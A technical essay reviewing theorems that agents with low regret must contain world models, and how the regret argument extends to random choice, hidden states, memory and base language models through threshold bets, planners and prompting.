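For example, if the goal is for the generator to be running at the next step, the best action is to pull the cord, whether a pull works 1% of the time or always. If the goal is for it to be off, the best action is to press stop. An agent could follow these two rules without knowing how often the cord works. We can infer from its choices that pulling the cord is at least as likely to start the generator as pressing stop is, but we can't infer either probability.

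The general proof considers an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal for every one-step goal, so any pattern of choices is consistent with any transition probabilities. Longer goals avoid this problem because they can make the agent choose between different numbers of successes for the same action. With one try, we can learn only whether P is above or below one half, and each further try lets us estimate P more precisely. For the generator with δ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 24 tries, or a depth of 49, to guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

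### The experiment used agents that already had a model

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results in each state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then recovered the transition function using a simpler set of goals, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures.

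None of the agents met the theorem's condition, so its guarantee did not apply to them. At every depth, each agent had a regret of 1 on some goals, meaning it had no chance of achieving them even though they were possible. The researchers instead measured average regret and found the greatest depth, n, at which each agent's average was no more than 0.04. Agents with more training reached greater depths, and the average error of the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as in the theorem.

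The paper's appendix shows that each agent learned an explicit model of the environment from its training data and used it to work out which alternative was more likely. The recovery method had access only to the agents' choices, so the experiment is a fair test of whether the method can recover a model from behaviour. It is not evidence that an agent trained without a model develops one, since these agents were designed to learn one.

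The appendix also reports results for deeper goals without more training. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50, and 0.031 at both depth 200 and depth 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600. The errors left at large depths were probably in the agents' own models, which deeper goals can reveal more precisely but can't correct. With 10,000 random steps, an agent sees each pairing of a state and an action about 100 times. If it estimates a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations, its average error will be about 0.03.

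### What the policy determines

As Richens and colleagues concede, the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model its policy determines. The agent may have calculated each choice from a stored value of 0.3 or learned the choices separately.

People have often cited the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic, and that a policy that takes the same action in every state would count as a model. Their own theorem rules out such a policy, because it can't have low regret across the generator goals when the right first action changes with k. Anyone who recovers the transition function can also use it to plan for goals that the agent has never pursued.

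The procedure produces an estimate even for an agent that is wrong about the world. If an agent believes that a pull works half the time, it will switch at k = 25, and the estimate will be 0.50. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent has very high regret on some goals. At k = 20, it bets on more than 20 successes, which has a chance of about 5%, when the alternative has a chance of 95%. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent has low regret as calculated with its own model, the same procedure recovers that model. So before we treat the recovered numbers as facts about the environment, we have to check how often the agent succeeds.

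The method can also miss an agent's accurate model if the agent plans badly and so has high regret. Richens and colleagues note that examining the agent's internal activations might reveal the model in that case.

### Agents that choose at random

Many trained agents choose their actions partly at random, which the original theorem doesn't allow. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents if δ is less than one half. The questioner now looks for the value of k at which the agent stops favouring "more than k", which may mean setting the same goal many times to see which action the agent chooses more often.

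The requirement on δ comes from the use of two alternatives. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to decide its first action and then completes the tries. Exactly one of the two predictions comes true, so the agent succeeds half the time whatever k is. No agent can succeed with probability above 1, so the coin-tosser's regret is at most one half on any of these goals, yet its choices contain no information about the generator. A deterministic agent can't guarantee this bound without such information, because it has to pick one alternative for each k.

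For N tries, which correspond to a depth of 2N + 1, Cifuentes proves that

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P)L / N] + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln[2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)].

For the generator with δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.11 for 50 tries and 0.029 for 500, compared with 0.068 and 0.022 for a deterministic agent. As δ approaches one half, L grows without bound and the guarantee disappears.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The theorem's formal language expresses "at most 15 successes in 50 tries" as a list of every sequence of successes and failures that qualifies. The two alternatives together include all 2⁵⁰ possible sequences, more than a million billion. Cifuentes calls the number of sequences in a goal its width, and shows that a width of two is enough for a deterministic agent with δ below one half.

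Such a goal might be either to pull the cord first and then succeed on 14 tries in a row, or to press stop first and then fail on 50 tries in a row. The probabilities are P¹⁴ and (1 − P)⁵⁰, so the agent's choice shows which is larger. With P = 0.3, an optimal agent chooses 14 successes over 50 failures, but 50 failures over 15 successes. Both choices can be right only if P is between about 0.292 and 0.302. In general, the error in the estimate of P shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. The original theorem's general limit on the error shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n, although the original goals already gave 1/n for an agent with no regret. Richens and colleagues had used goals of the same kind in their experiment because these goals were simpler to implement.

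The simpler goals weaken the theorem's premise, since the agent has to do well on far fewer goals, but they make the premise much harder to check. With the original goals, one alternative always has at least a one-half chance of success, so we can estimate an agent's regret from a few hundred runs. With the simpler goals, the agent may need 14 successes in a row, which has a probability of about one in 21 million. An evaluator would need tens of millions of runs to see an optimal agent succeed once or twice, and many more to tell whether another agent was succeeding nearly as often.

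### Average regret

The experiment suggested that low average regret might be enough to recover a model, even if an agent fails completely on some goals. Nayebi (2026) proves a theorem of this kind in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, and it also covers agents that choose at random. The theorem uses regret averaged over all the generator-style goals, with equal weight on every transition and every k, to bound the average error of the recovered probabilities.

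The proof depends on how much regret a wrong choice causes. For a goal with two alternatives, exactly one of which will come true, let m be the distance between either alternative's probability and one half. If an agent makes the wrong choice with probability w, and completes the tries whichever alternative it picks, its regret is

regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

For the generator at k = 20, where the probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.05, always choosing wrongly gives a regret of 0.95. At k = 15, where they are 0.57 and 0.43, it gives a regret of only 0.24. An agent with low average regret must therefore choose correctly in the clear cases, but it can often choose wrongly near the switch. These errors matter less as the number of tries grows, because the range of k with nearly equal probabilities grows only as the square root of the number of tries.

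Nayebi estimates P by adding up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k" over all k, subtracting a half from the total and dividing by the number of tries. If the average regret is 0.04 and there are 500 tries, the theorem limits the average error to about 0.14. Roughly 0.06 of that limit comes from the regret and doesn't go away with more tries.

In the original theorem, enough depth could make up for any regret below 1, but depth may not help when only the average regret is bounded. An agent with an average regret of 0.04 may be failing completely on 4% of the goals, and those may all concern the same few transitions. Its choices then needn't contain any information about those transitions, however deep the goals are. The original theorem avoids this problem by requiring low regret on every goal, which makes it hard to show that a real agent meets the requirement. Average loss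 has a similar weakness to average regret, since a model with a low average loss can be badly wrong in a small share of contexts.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

The recovered probabilities are interventional if an action has the same effect when the agent chooses it as when it is imposed. This is true of the generator because only the state, which the agent can see, affects both the agent's choice and the result of the pull. Nayebi also covers cases where this is only approximately true. If the probabilities that govern the agent's choices differ from the interventional ones by at most some amount, the limit on the average error increases by that amount.

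Even a perfectly recovered transition function doesn't generally answer counterfactual questions, as in the smoking stove example. Nayebi proves this with a case like the following. Suppose a machine tosses a hidden fair coin each time someone presses button A or button B, then shows a 0 or a 1. One version shows the coin's result for either button, while the other reverses it for B. In both versions, each button gives a 1 half the time, so the transition function is the same. But if someone presses A and sees a 1, pressing B instead would have shown a 1 on the first version and a 0 on the second.

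To tell the two apart, we would need to know how the same coin toss affects the results of both buttons, and we can't learn that by pressing them separately, however many times we do it. The exception is an environment with no randomness, where each action has only one possible result in each state, so the transition function also determines what would have happened under a different action.

### Hidden states

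The original theorem requires the agent to see the whole state. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent that sees only part of the state would have to learn about the hidden variables. The two later papers seem to disagree on this. Cifuentes proves that the transition function can still be recovered when states are hidden, while Nayebi argues that low regret doesn't in general reveal the hidden dynamics. Their conclusions differ because the goals they give the agent refer to different things.

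Cifuentes keeps goals that refer to the true state. Suppose the generator is in a soundproof shed, so the agent can never tell whether it is running. The agent can still pull the cord and press stop at random. With no deadline, it will eventually have pulled the cord 50 times while the generator was off, though it won't know when that happens. The chance of at most 15 successes is still 0.57. The agent therefore faces the same choice at the first step as before, and to choose well it still has to know roughly how often a pull works. The limit on the error is the same as for agents that see the state and choose at random.

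The result therefore holds even when every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls counterintuitive. An agent can achieve such a goal without knowing it has done so, and only someone who can see the underlying states can measure its regret. The argument also assumes that the agent faces no penalty for taking longer. If it had to finish quickly, moving at random would no longer be the best method, and Cifuentes notes that the result might then fail.

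The result fails if goals refer only to what the agent observes. In the shed, the agent observes the same thing after every action, so the generator doesn't affect whether it achieves a goal about its observations and actions. An optimal agent would behave the same way whether a pull worked 30% of the time, always or never, so its choices can't reveal that probability. In most real cases, observations reveal only part of the state, and Cifuentes leaves open which transitions someone could recover then.

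Nayebi uses goals about observations from the start. For these goals, an agent needs the predictive state, which is the set of probabilities, given the history so far, of all future observations under each possible sequence of actions. In Nayebi's basic test, the agent bets on whether some observation will follow a given sequence of actions. Low average regret means the agent seldom bets wrongly when one outcome is much more likely than the other.

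These bets show which outcome the agent should expect, but not how likely it is. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides at the start whether a screen will show 0 forever or 1 forever, and the probability of 0 is 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another. An optimal agent makes the same bets in both environments before the screen lights up, so a simple bet on one event can't recover its probability. The generator goals can recover probabilities because they can vary k, and Nayebi shows that comparing the event with lotteries of known probability also works.

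### What an agent must remember

When an agent can't see the whole state, it may have to remember what it saw earlier. Nayebi proves a lower bound on the regret of an agent whose memory is the same after two different histories.

Suppose an agent walks past a flag on its way to a hut. The chance of snow is 90% if the flag was flying and 10% if it wasn't. In the evening, with the flag out of sight, the agent has to bet on whether it will snow. If its memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way in both. If the two cases are equally common, it will then be right only half the time. An agent that remembered the flag would be right 90% of the time, so the forgetful agent's regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44.

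If only a tenth of the evaluation depends on the flag, forgetting it still adds at least 0.044 to the agent's average regret. An agent whose average regret is below 0.044 must therefore be able to tell the two histories apart. This parallels the earlier argument about excess loss and merged world states and has the same weakness, because forgetting something the tests rarely depend on adds very little regret. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

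If two agents have almost no regret on the same tests, and neither makes any distinction in memory beyond those that change a confident bet, then their memories divide up the possible histories in the same way. Their memory states therefore match, apart from their labels. The assumption that neither agent remembers anything unnecessary is strong, and low regret alone doesn't guarantee it.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that act in several environments without being told which one they are in. Suppose there are two huts that look identical. In the first, lighting the stove raises the chance of a warm morning from 0.4 to 0.8. In the second, lighting it lowers the chance from 1.0 to 0.6. An agent that wants a warm morning needs to light the stove in the first hut and leave it unlit in the second. Because the huts look the same, it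 can do well in both only if it remembers what happened on earlier evenings.

The theorem applies to a state that every nearly optimal agent is likely to reach in both environments, and where the good actions in one environment are all bad in the other. If the agent scores close to the best possible in each environment, its memory on reaching that state must have a different probability distribution in each. Yamin and colleagues measure this difference by total variation, and the minimum they prove depends on how many points a wrong action loses and how late the choice comes. Suppose a reward loses 5% of its value for each step of delay, the agent always reaches the state at step 10, and a wrong action there loses 0.5 points. If the agent's total score in each environment is within 0.03 points of the best possible, the two distributions must differ by at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. If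 it reaches the state only at step 50, the theorem requires no difference, because a mistake that late hardly affects the total score.

An agent can remember which hut it is in without knowing the transition probabilities for that hut. Its memory might hold a single bit that means "light the stove". Yamin and colleagues therefore need additional assumptions to recover the transition probabilities from an agent's memory. They add a set of goals whose values depend only on what happens at the next step, and assume that the memory contains enough information to estimate the value of every action for each of these goals. A decoder can then approximately reconstruct the local transition probabilities, to the level of detail that the goals test.

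The result follows mostly from these assumptions, because a memory from which someone can estimate the value of every action, including those the agent wouldn't choose, already contains predictions about what each action would do. The procedure of Richens and colleagues needs less information, only the agent's first action for each goal, but it requires an agent that accepts whatever goals the questioner chooses and pursues them with low regret.

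## How to apply the regret argument to a base model

The theorem of Richens and colleagues is about a policy, which takes a goal and returns an action. A base model takes text and returns a probability for each possible next token, so its regret can't be measured until someone adds a rule that turns those probabilities into choices. As Dubois points out, these probabilities hold all the content of a language model, so they must serve as both a simulation of the world and an agent acting in it. In the theorem, the two are separate because the environment determines what follows an action and the agent only chooses the action.

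An evaluator can supply the missing policy by betting on the model's probabilities, giving its predictions to a planner, or prompting it to act. The resulting regret is always that of the model combined with the betting rule, planner, or prompt, and how much the model contributes to it varies considerably.

### Betting on the model's probabilities

A yes-or-no event, such as a warm morning at the hut, has true probability p given the context, and the model gives it probability q. A bettor can either bet on the event or take a lottery ticket that wins with known probability λ. We can turn the model's probability into a choice by having the bettor bet on the event if q is greater than λ and take the ticket otherwise.

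The best achievable chance of winning is the larger of p and λ. The rule achieves it whenever p and q are on the same side of λ. When λ falls between them, the rule makes the wrong choice and gives up the difference between p and λ. Averaged over all λ from 0 to 1, this loss is the area of a triangle whose base and height both equal the gap between p and q:

average shortfall = (p − q)²/2.

For example, suppose that p is 0.7 and q is 0.9, and that the bettor faces ten evenly spaced tickets.

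| Ticket's chance | Rule's choice | Chance of winning | Best chance | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.65 (seven tickets) | Event | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.75 | Event | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | Event | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | Ticket | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The shortfalls add up to 0.20, or 0.02 per ticket, which matches the formula. So betting well against every ticket is the same as having a small squared error.

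By Pinsker's inequality, if the excess loss on the event is ε nats, the squared error is at most ε/2, so the average shortfall is at most ε/4. The 0.9 forecast has an excess loss of 0.15 nats, so the bound is 0.038, about twice the actual shortfall. The bound also holds for averages over many contexts. If a model's excess loss on such events averages 0.01 nats, its average chance of winning falls short by at most 0.0025.

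Regret is the shortfall divided by the best achievable chance of winning, so it can be larger than the shortfall. If an event never happens and the model gives it probability 0.1, the average shortfall is only 0.005. But each wrong choice gives up a ticket that might have won and takes a certain loss, which is a regret of 1, so the average regret is 0.1. The model's excess loss is 0.105 nats. In general, the average regret over all tickets is never more than ε. For example, when q is above p, the average regret is q − p − p ln(q/p). The excess loss is (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] − p ln(q/p), which is at least as large because (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] is at least q − p.

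A low excess loss therefore guarantees low regret on threshold bets, but the converse doesn't hold. Suppose an event has a probability of one in 1,000 and a model gives it one in a billion. Its average shortfall is 0.0000005, while its excess loss is 0.013 nats. The error matters only for the very few tickets with a low enough chance, but the logarithm penalises it heavily when the event occurs.

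The event can also take many tokens to describe. For example, the generator goals depend on whether at most 15 of 50 tries succeed. A base model gives this a probability too, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations in which it happens. But if a log of 50 tries takes 500 tokens, an excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats. The limit on the average shortfall is then 1.25, which is too high to rule anything out. To guarantee an average shortfall of at most 0.01 on these bets, the excess would have to be below 0.00008 nats per token.

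### From bets back to probabilities

Nayebi proves a result in the opposite direction. An agent faces K evenly spaced tickets, like the ten in the table, and the estimate of p is the share of them against which it backs the event. (For an agent that chooses at random, the estimate uses its probability of backing the event against each ticket.) If the agent's average regret is δ, the average squared error of the estimates is at most

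2δ + 1/(4K²).

With δ = 0.005 and K = 10, this limit is 0.0125, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.11. The second term comes from rounding, because ten tickets can locate a probability only to within 0.05. Using 100 tickets would lower the limit only to about 0.01, because the rest comes from the regret.

The proof doesn't assume that the agent follows a threshold rule. If an agent backs the event against a given share of the tickets, its shortfall is smallest when those tickets have the lowest chances, as they do under the threshold rule. A more erratic agent with the same estimate must have a larger shortfall, so the limit also covers it.

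In the example, the rule backed the event against nine tickets out of ten, so the estimate is 0.9, which is the model's q rather than the true probability of 0.7. The average regret was 0.024, which allows a squared error of up to 0.051, and the actual squared error is 0.04. So for a base model, the procedure only returns the probability that went into the rule, rounded to the nearest tenth, and anyone who can see the model's output could have read that probability directly. The bets are still useful for converting an excess loss in nats into the regret from acting on it, and for recovering probabilities from systems that act without revealing any.

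Unlike the single-step goals of Richens and colleagues, a single-step bet can reveal a probability, because the ticket provides a known chance to compare it with. An even bet has no such ticket, so the agent backs either the event or its opposite, and the right choice depends only on whether p is above one half. This is equivalent to the case K = 1, where the limit on the squared error is 0.25 even for an agent with no regret, so the estimate could be off by 0.5.

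Nayebi also proves that making even bets on more events doesn't always solve the problem. In the example of the screen that will show 0 forever or 1 forever, every event is certain, impossible, or as likely as one of the two digits. The right even bets are therefore the same whether the probability of 0 is 0.6 or 0.9.

Accuracy on a yes-or-no benchmark is equivalent to a score for bets at even odds, so it depends only on which answer the model thinks is more likely. A base model that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 scores the same as one that always gives it 0.99. High accuracy therefore can't show that a model's probabilities are close to the true ones, even if the benchmark is large.

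Threshold bets recover one probability at a time. To recover a rule for updating predictions after each action and observation, Nayebi needs the stronger assumption that a finite set of core predictions is enough and that each action and observation changes them in a fixed linear way. The questioner must also be able to return to chosen histories. This is easy with a base model, because anyone can give it the same text again, but the probabilities estimated from the bets have to be extremely accurate. With ten core predictions, five actions and 20 possible observations, and assuming that solving for the rule doesn't magnify errors, the guarantee applies only if the limit on the squared error is below about 0.000025. That requires more than 100 tickets per prediction and an average regret below about 0.00001.

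### Bets about imposed actions

Bets reveal the probability of whatever event settles them. In the hospital where doctors treated mainly severe cases, a perfect predictor of the records gives treated patients a 63% chance of recovery. If the hospital's records settle the bets, the predictor's bets are always right. If someone instead assigns the treatment regardless of severity, 75% of treated patients recover, and the predictor wrongly takes every ticket with a chance between 0.63 and 0.75. Its average shortfall is 0.0072, even though its excess loss on the records is zero.

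This doesn't contradict the limit of ε/4, because ε has to be measured on the same outcomes as the bets. On patients who receive the treatment by assignment, the predictor's excess loss is about 0.033 nats, which allows a shortfall of up to about 0.008.

Nayebi's tests meet this requirement by design, because the environment carries out a sequence of actions fixed in advance, regardless of how the agent bets. With a base model, a researcher could choose actions at random and settle the bets by how the environment responds. Unlike low regret on bets about ordinary text, low regret on these bets would support a claim about the effects of actions.

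### Planning with the model's predictions

A planner is a program that predicts the outcome of each of many possible plans and picks the plan with the best predicted outcome. A base model can make these predictions. Zhu names several systems, including WebDreamer and WebEvolver, that use a language model as a separate simulator in this way.

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how much a planner can lose through errors in its forecasts. If the total variation distance between the model's distribution for the next state and the true one is never more than ε, then replacing the true distribution with the model's at one step of a plan changes the probability of success by at most ε. Replacing it at all H steps changes that probability by at most Hε. The planner may underestimate the best plan and overestimate the plan it chooses, each by up to Hε, so the chosen plan's probability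 of success is at most 2Hε below the best plan's. For ε = 0.01 and H = 20, that limit is 0.4. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, prove a version for agents that choose which machine-learning program to run, with an extra term for errors in scoring the predicted result.

Small errors can cause a loss nearly this large. For example, suppose plans A and B each have 20 steps, and every step of A is certain to work while each step of B works 98% of the time. A model that gives every step a 99% chance is off by only one percentage point per step, but it rates the two plans equally. A planner using this model might pick B and succeed 67% of the time, when A would have succeeded every time.

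For other goals the lemma is far too pessimistic. With 50 tries of the generator, its bound allows the maximum loss at an error of just 0.01 per try. But a planner that assumes a success probability of 0.31 instead of 0.30 makes the same first choice as an optimal agent for every value of k.

Someone who starts from excess loss can also get a tighter limit on the planner's loss than the lemma gives. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the divergence at each step is at most 0.0002 nats. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation at each step to 0.01, and the lemma then limits the planner's loss to 0.4. But the divergences add up to at most 0.004 nats over the plan, and applying Pinsker's inequality once to that total limits the forecast error to 0.045 and the planner's loss to 0.09. The 0.0002 nats must cover the whole description of a state, so a 50-token description allows an average of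 0.000004 nats per token.

All of these limits require the model to be accurate wherever the best plan and the chosen plan lead. A low average loss doesn't ensure this accuracy, and planning makes the errors matter more because a planner tends to pick plans whose success the model overestimates. Suppose there are 1,000 possible actions, of which 999 succeed half the time and one never succeeds. A model gives the correct probability of success for the 999 and 0.9 for the other. Its excess loss averaged over the actions is about 0.002 nats, but the planner picks the action that never succeeds and has a regret of 1.

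Lee and colleagues construct a case in which training for low loss leads to the wrong choice. One program succeeds 80% of the time and another 30%. Each program's log has one entry recording whether it succeeded and ten irrelevant yes-or-no entries, which are "yes" 10% of the time for the better program and 90% of the time for the worse one. The model can learn only a single rate for all of a program's entries, and the rates with the lowest loss are about 0.16 for the better program and 0.85 for the worse one. A planner that uses these rates to predict success always picks the worse program. The model's excess loss is fairly high, at about 0.09 nats per entry. But with 1,000 irrelevant entries instead of ten, the excess falls to about 0.001 nats per entry, and the planner still picks the worse program. Language models are much more flexible than this, but the example shows that when most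 of the text is irrelevant, an error that leads a planner to the wrong choice can add very little to the average loss.

An agent can do worse with poor forecasts than with none. Lee and colleagues experimented with agents that search for good machine-learning programs. A fast selector that picked the better of two programs 56% of the time lowered all three agents' final scores. The agents treated its guesses as real results.

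### Crediting the model, the planner or the prompt

If a model and a planner together have low regret, the theorem shows that the combination determines the transition probabilities, but it doesn't show whether they come from the model or the planner. A planner for the generator goals has to calculate binomial probabilities and keep count over 50 tries. The model contributes one number, 0.30. If a programmer had written 0.30 into the planner, the recovery procedure would return it even with the model disconnected.

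One way to test whether the recovered probability comes from the model is to keep the planner and change the model. If the new model gives a pull a 50% chance, the recovered probability should move from 0.30 to 0.50. If it stays at 0.30, it comes from somewhere else.

A researcher can also hold the predictions fixed and vary the rest of the system. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) did this in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, using a simulated robot arm to stack three blocks. A perfect simulator supplied the predictions, and a separate component chose which actions the search considered. When the search budget was small, errors in that component led to catastrophic failures. High regret in such a system therefore needn't mean that its predictions are bad. The paper also extends the theorem to agents that carry out intentions expressed in language, and proves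 that these agents must have a partial world model, which covers only some states and actions.

Choices alone can't show whether a system makes predictions. Lee and colleagues prove that for every selector that predicts an outcome before deciding, there is one that decides directly and makes the same choices with the same probabilities, and vice versa. They trained a direct selector, ForeCritic, from a decision model whose main weights are those of a base model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They kept these weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights on 5,000 pairs of programs that had been run. Training raised ForeCritic's accuracy at picking the better program from 54.5% to 79.4%, whereas general-purpose language models achieved 53–62%. The gain may have come from new knowledge about programs, better use of what the base model had already learned, or both, and the scores can't show which.

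### Prompting the model to act

The remaining method is to describe the situation and the goal in text and treat the model's continuation as its action. But a base model continues a text as the writer would have, whether or not the writer would have chosen well.

Suppose the hospital's records include severity, so a perfect predictor gets all four recovery rates right. When it continues a note about a mild case, the patient is treated 10% of the time, as in the records. With these decisions, 81% of mild patients recover, compared with 90% if all were treated, so the regret is 10%. If the likelier continuation is always chosen, no mild patient is treated and the regret rises to 11%. But if the note already says that the doctor treated the patient, the same model correctly gives a 90% chance of recovery. A planner would use that figure, but prompting the model only for a decision does not.

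This is an example of the problem Richens and colleagues concede, that a system can have an accurate world model and still choose poorly. We should expect this from a base model, because next-token training teaches it to predict the likely action, even when another action would be more successful. High regret under a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a world model.

Low regret under a prompt is stronger evidence, but the prompt may have supplied the knowledge. If the prompt contains a log in which 30 of 100 pulls started the generator, a model can read the probability from the log. A researcher could change the log to 50 starts and see whether the recovered probability moves to 0.50. If it does, the experiment shows that the model can learn from its context, but not that it learned anything about generators from its training corpus.

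Testing one model as both a simulator and an agent would help to separate what it can predict from what it does. *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) uses language models in both roles in small grid worlds, where they simulate the grid for a reinforcement-learning agent and also choose moves directly. If a model performs well as a simulator but badly as an agent, the fault lies in the step from prediction to action.

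Results for post-trained models don't carry over to the base models behind them. Ge and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to forecast the result of each action before taking it. During reinforcement learning, its forecast accuracy rose from 44% to 69%. The trained agent solved 57.2% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 25.0% before the training. Training after the original model was complete therefore improved both its knowledge of what actions do and its success in using that knowledge.

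### Attempts on language models

Nobody appears to have published a run of the recovery procedure on a language model, base or post-trained. Some work on language models cites the theorem as motivation, such as *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which uses it to support training a language model to simulate agents' environments. The theorem supports this only indirectly, because it shows that a capable agent must have a world model, not that having one is enough to act capably.

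A researcher can also build a transition table by asking the model for transitions. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-Generated Procedural Knowledge for Virtual Laboratory Planning* (2026) has a language model generate many transitions and counts how often each next state follows a given state and action. The result has the same form as the table that the theorem recovers. However, it comes from the model's statements instead of its choices, so a regret bound doesn't limit its error, and someone has to check it against the real environment.

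The experiment closest to threshold betting is in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they collected 16 outputs, including stated probabilities and decisions with instructed thresholds. The threshold instructions came in three equivalent forms. For example, acting when the probability is above one third is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to taking a bet at 2:1 odds.

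Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict held-out outputs. For highly capable models, this number ranked the outputs correctly about 80–95% of the time. The predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate for forms of instruction and subject areas missing from the data used to fit the method. Weaker models' choices followed the inferred belief only loosely.

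These results suggest that capable models bet consistently enough for a threshold test to work. They don't measure regret, though, because a model can bet consistently on a wrong probability. Smolin and Wilder also found that a weaker model's decisions may reflect a single underlying number without following the instructed thresholds. This would bias Nayebi's estimate, which assumes that the model treats each ticket's chance as stated. If a model told to act above 33% acts only above 50%, the estimate of its probability will be too low.

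Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions on medical diagnosis tasks, asking for each in a separate context. If a model's stated probability contained all the information the model used, also knowing its decision wouldn't help an observer predict the true diagnosis. It did help, though only slightly for the strongest models. Choices can therefore reveal knowledge that a model's stated probabilities leave out, which is a reason to try recovery from choices even when a model will state its probabilities.

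A bet also has to be about an event in the world to test for a world model. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) uses prompts that resemble threshold bets, with a choice between a p% chance of winning $100 and a chance described in words. The value of p at which a model switches shows what probability it attaches to the words, not to an event in the world.

Running the recovery procedure on a base model would take only about 12,000 prompts for an environment with 20 states, five actions and 50-try goals. Interpreting a failure would be harder. A base model might give a single pull the correct probability of 0.30 and still not switch near k = 15, because it can't work out the binomial probabilities. A researcher would therefore need to compare the one-step probabilities the model outputs with those its choices imply. If only the output probabilities are accurate, the model has learned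 the transitions but can't use them to choose.

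## Both arguments applied to one environment

Suppose a machine has several states and several levers. In state s, pressing one of the levers moves the machine to state s′ with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves it in s. A predictor trained on complete logs, which record every action and the states before and after it, has an average excess loss of 0.001 nats per prediction. An agent operating the same machine has a regret of at most 0.1 on every goal up to depth 101. The predictor's loss limits how far the probability recovered from it can be from 0.3, and the agent's regret does the same for the probability recovered from the agent.

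The logs record the full state, so they don't have the problem the hospital's records had. The predictor's probabilities are estimates of what happens when someone imposes an action.

### How close each argument gets

The limit on the predictor's error depends on how often this lever appears in the logs. If 10% of predictions concern it, all the excess loss could fall on those predictions, at 0.01 nats each, and the error is at most about 0.07. If only 1% concern it, the excess could be 0.1 nats each, and the limit rises to about 0.22. At 0.1%, the limit is 0.71, which is uninformative because an estimate of 0.3 can't be wrong by more than 0.7 anyway.

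The agent's limit is 0.068, the same as for the generator. It holds however rare the lever is in the logs, and even if there are no logs. The agent's and predictor's limits are equal when the lever accounts for about 11% of predictions. If it accounted for half, the predictor's limit would be 0.032, and the agent would need low regret on goals of depth about 470 to match it.

Recovering the number takes much less work with the predictor than with the agent. We write "state s, lever pressed" and read off the probabilities of all the next states in one query. With the agent, we need about six either-or questions for each probability, all concerning a run of 50 presses. For a machine with 20 states and five actions, the predictor needs 100 queries and the agent needs about 12,000.

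However, both arguments first require evidence that loss or regret is low. Anyone who can press the lever 165 times can estimate the 0.3 probability directly, to within 0.07 with 95% confidence. Carrying out a single either-or goal three times takes about as many presses, and three runs are far too few to measure an agent's regret. Recovering the probability from the model or agent therefore saves effort only if there is already good evidence of low loss or low regret, or if pressing the lever is expensive or dangerous.

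### A transition with probability 0.001

Suppose that pressing the lever also jams the machine once in 1,000 presses. Like the flooding of the generator's engine, this is rare enough to be missed in an estimate based on the agent's choices, since the limit on the error is 0.0047. With 50 tries, an optimal agent's choices give an estimate of zero for any transition with a probability below about 0.014, because the transition will then probably not occur in 50 tries. With the simpler two-option goals that Cifuentes proposes, that threshold rises to about 0.056 for up to 50 tries. Detecting the jam takes about 700 tries with the original goals and about 6,900 with the simpler ones.

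A language model can treat the jam as almost impossible and still have low log loss. If it gives the jam one chance in a million, its excess loss is only 0.0059 nats per press, which is within the 0.01 nats available when the lever accounts for 10% of predictions. A predictor that gives the jam a probability of zero has an infinite loss if a jam occurs, but this offers no extra protection here, because a language model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero.

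The table lists the recovered values that are compatible with each premise, calculated directly rather than from the general limits.

| Premise | Lever works (true value 0.3) | Lever jams (true value 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss of 0.001 nats, lever in 10% of predictions | 0.24 to 0.37 | 1 in 60 million to 0.014 |
| Excess loss of 0.001 nats, lever in 1% of predictions | 0.13 to 0.52 | Practically 0 to 0.10 |
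| Regret of at most 0.1, goals with 50 tries | 0.30 | 0 |

These errors matter for a plan that presses the lever 1,000 times. The true chance of at least one jam is 63%. A predictor that assigns each press a one-in-a-million chance of jamming implies a 0.1% chance, and the table recovered from the agent implies zero.

### A good predictor that fails in a rare state

A predictor can have low loss even when acting on its predictions leads to high regret. Suppose one in 10,000 predictions is made in a state r, where the left lever always moves the machine on and the right lever does nothing. The predictor reverses this, giving the right lever a 99% chance of moving the machine on and the left lever 1%. Its excess loss in r is 4.6 nats per prediction, but this adds only 0.00046 nats to the average, less than half of the 0.001 we allowed.

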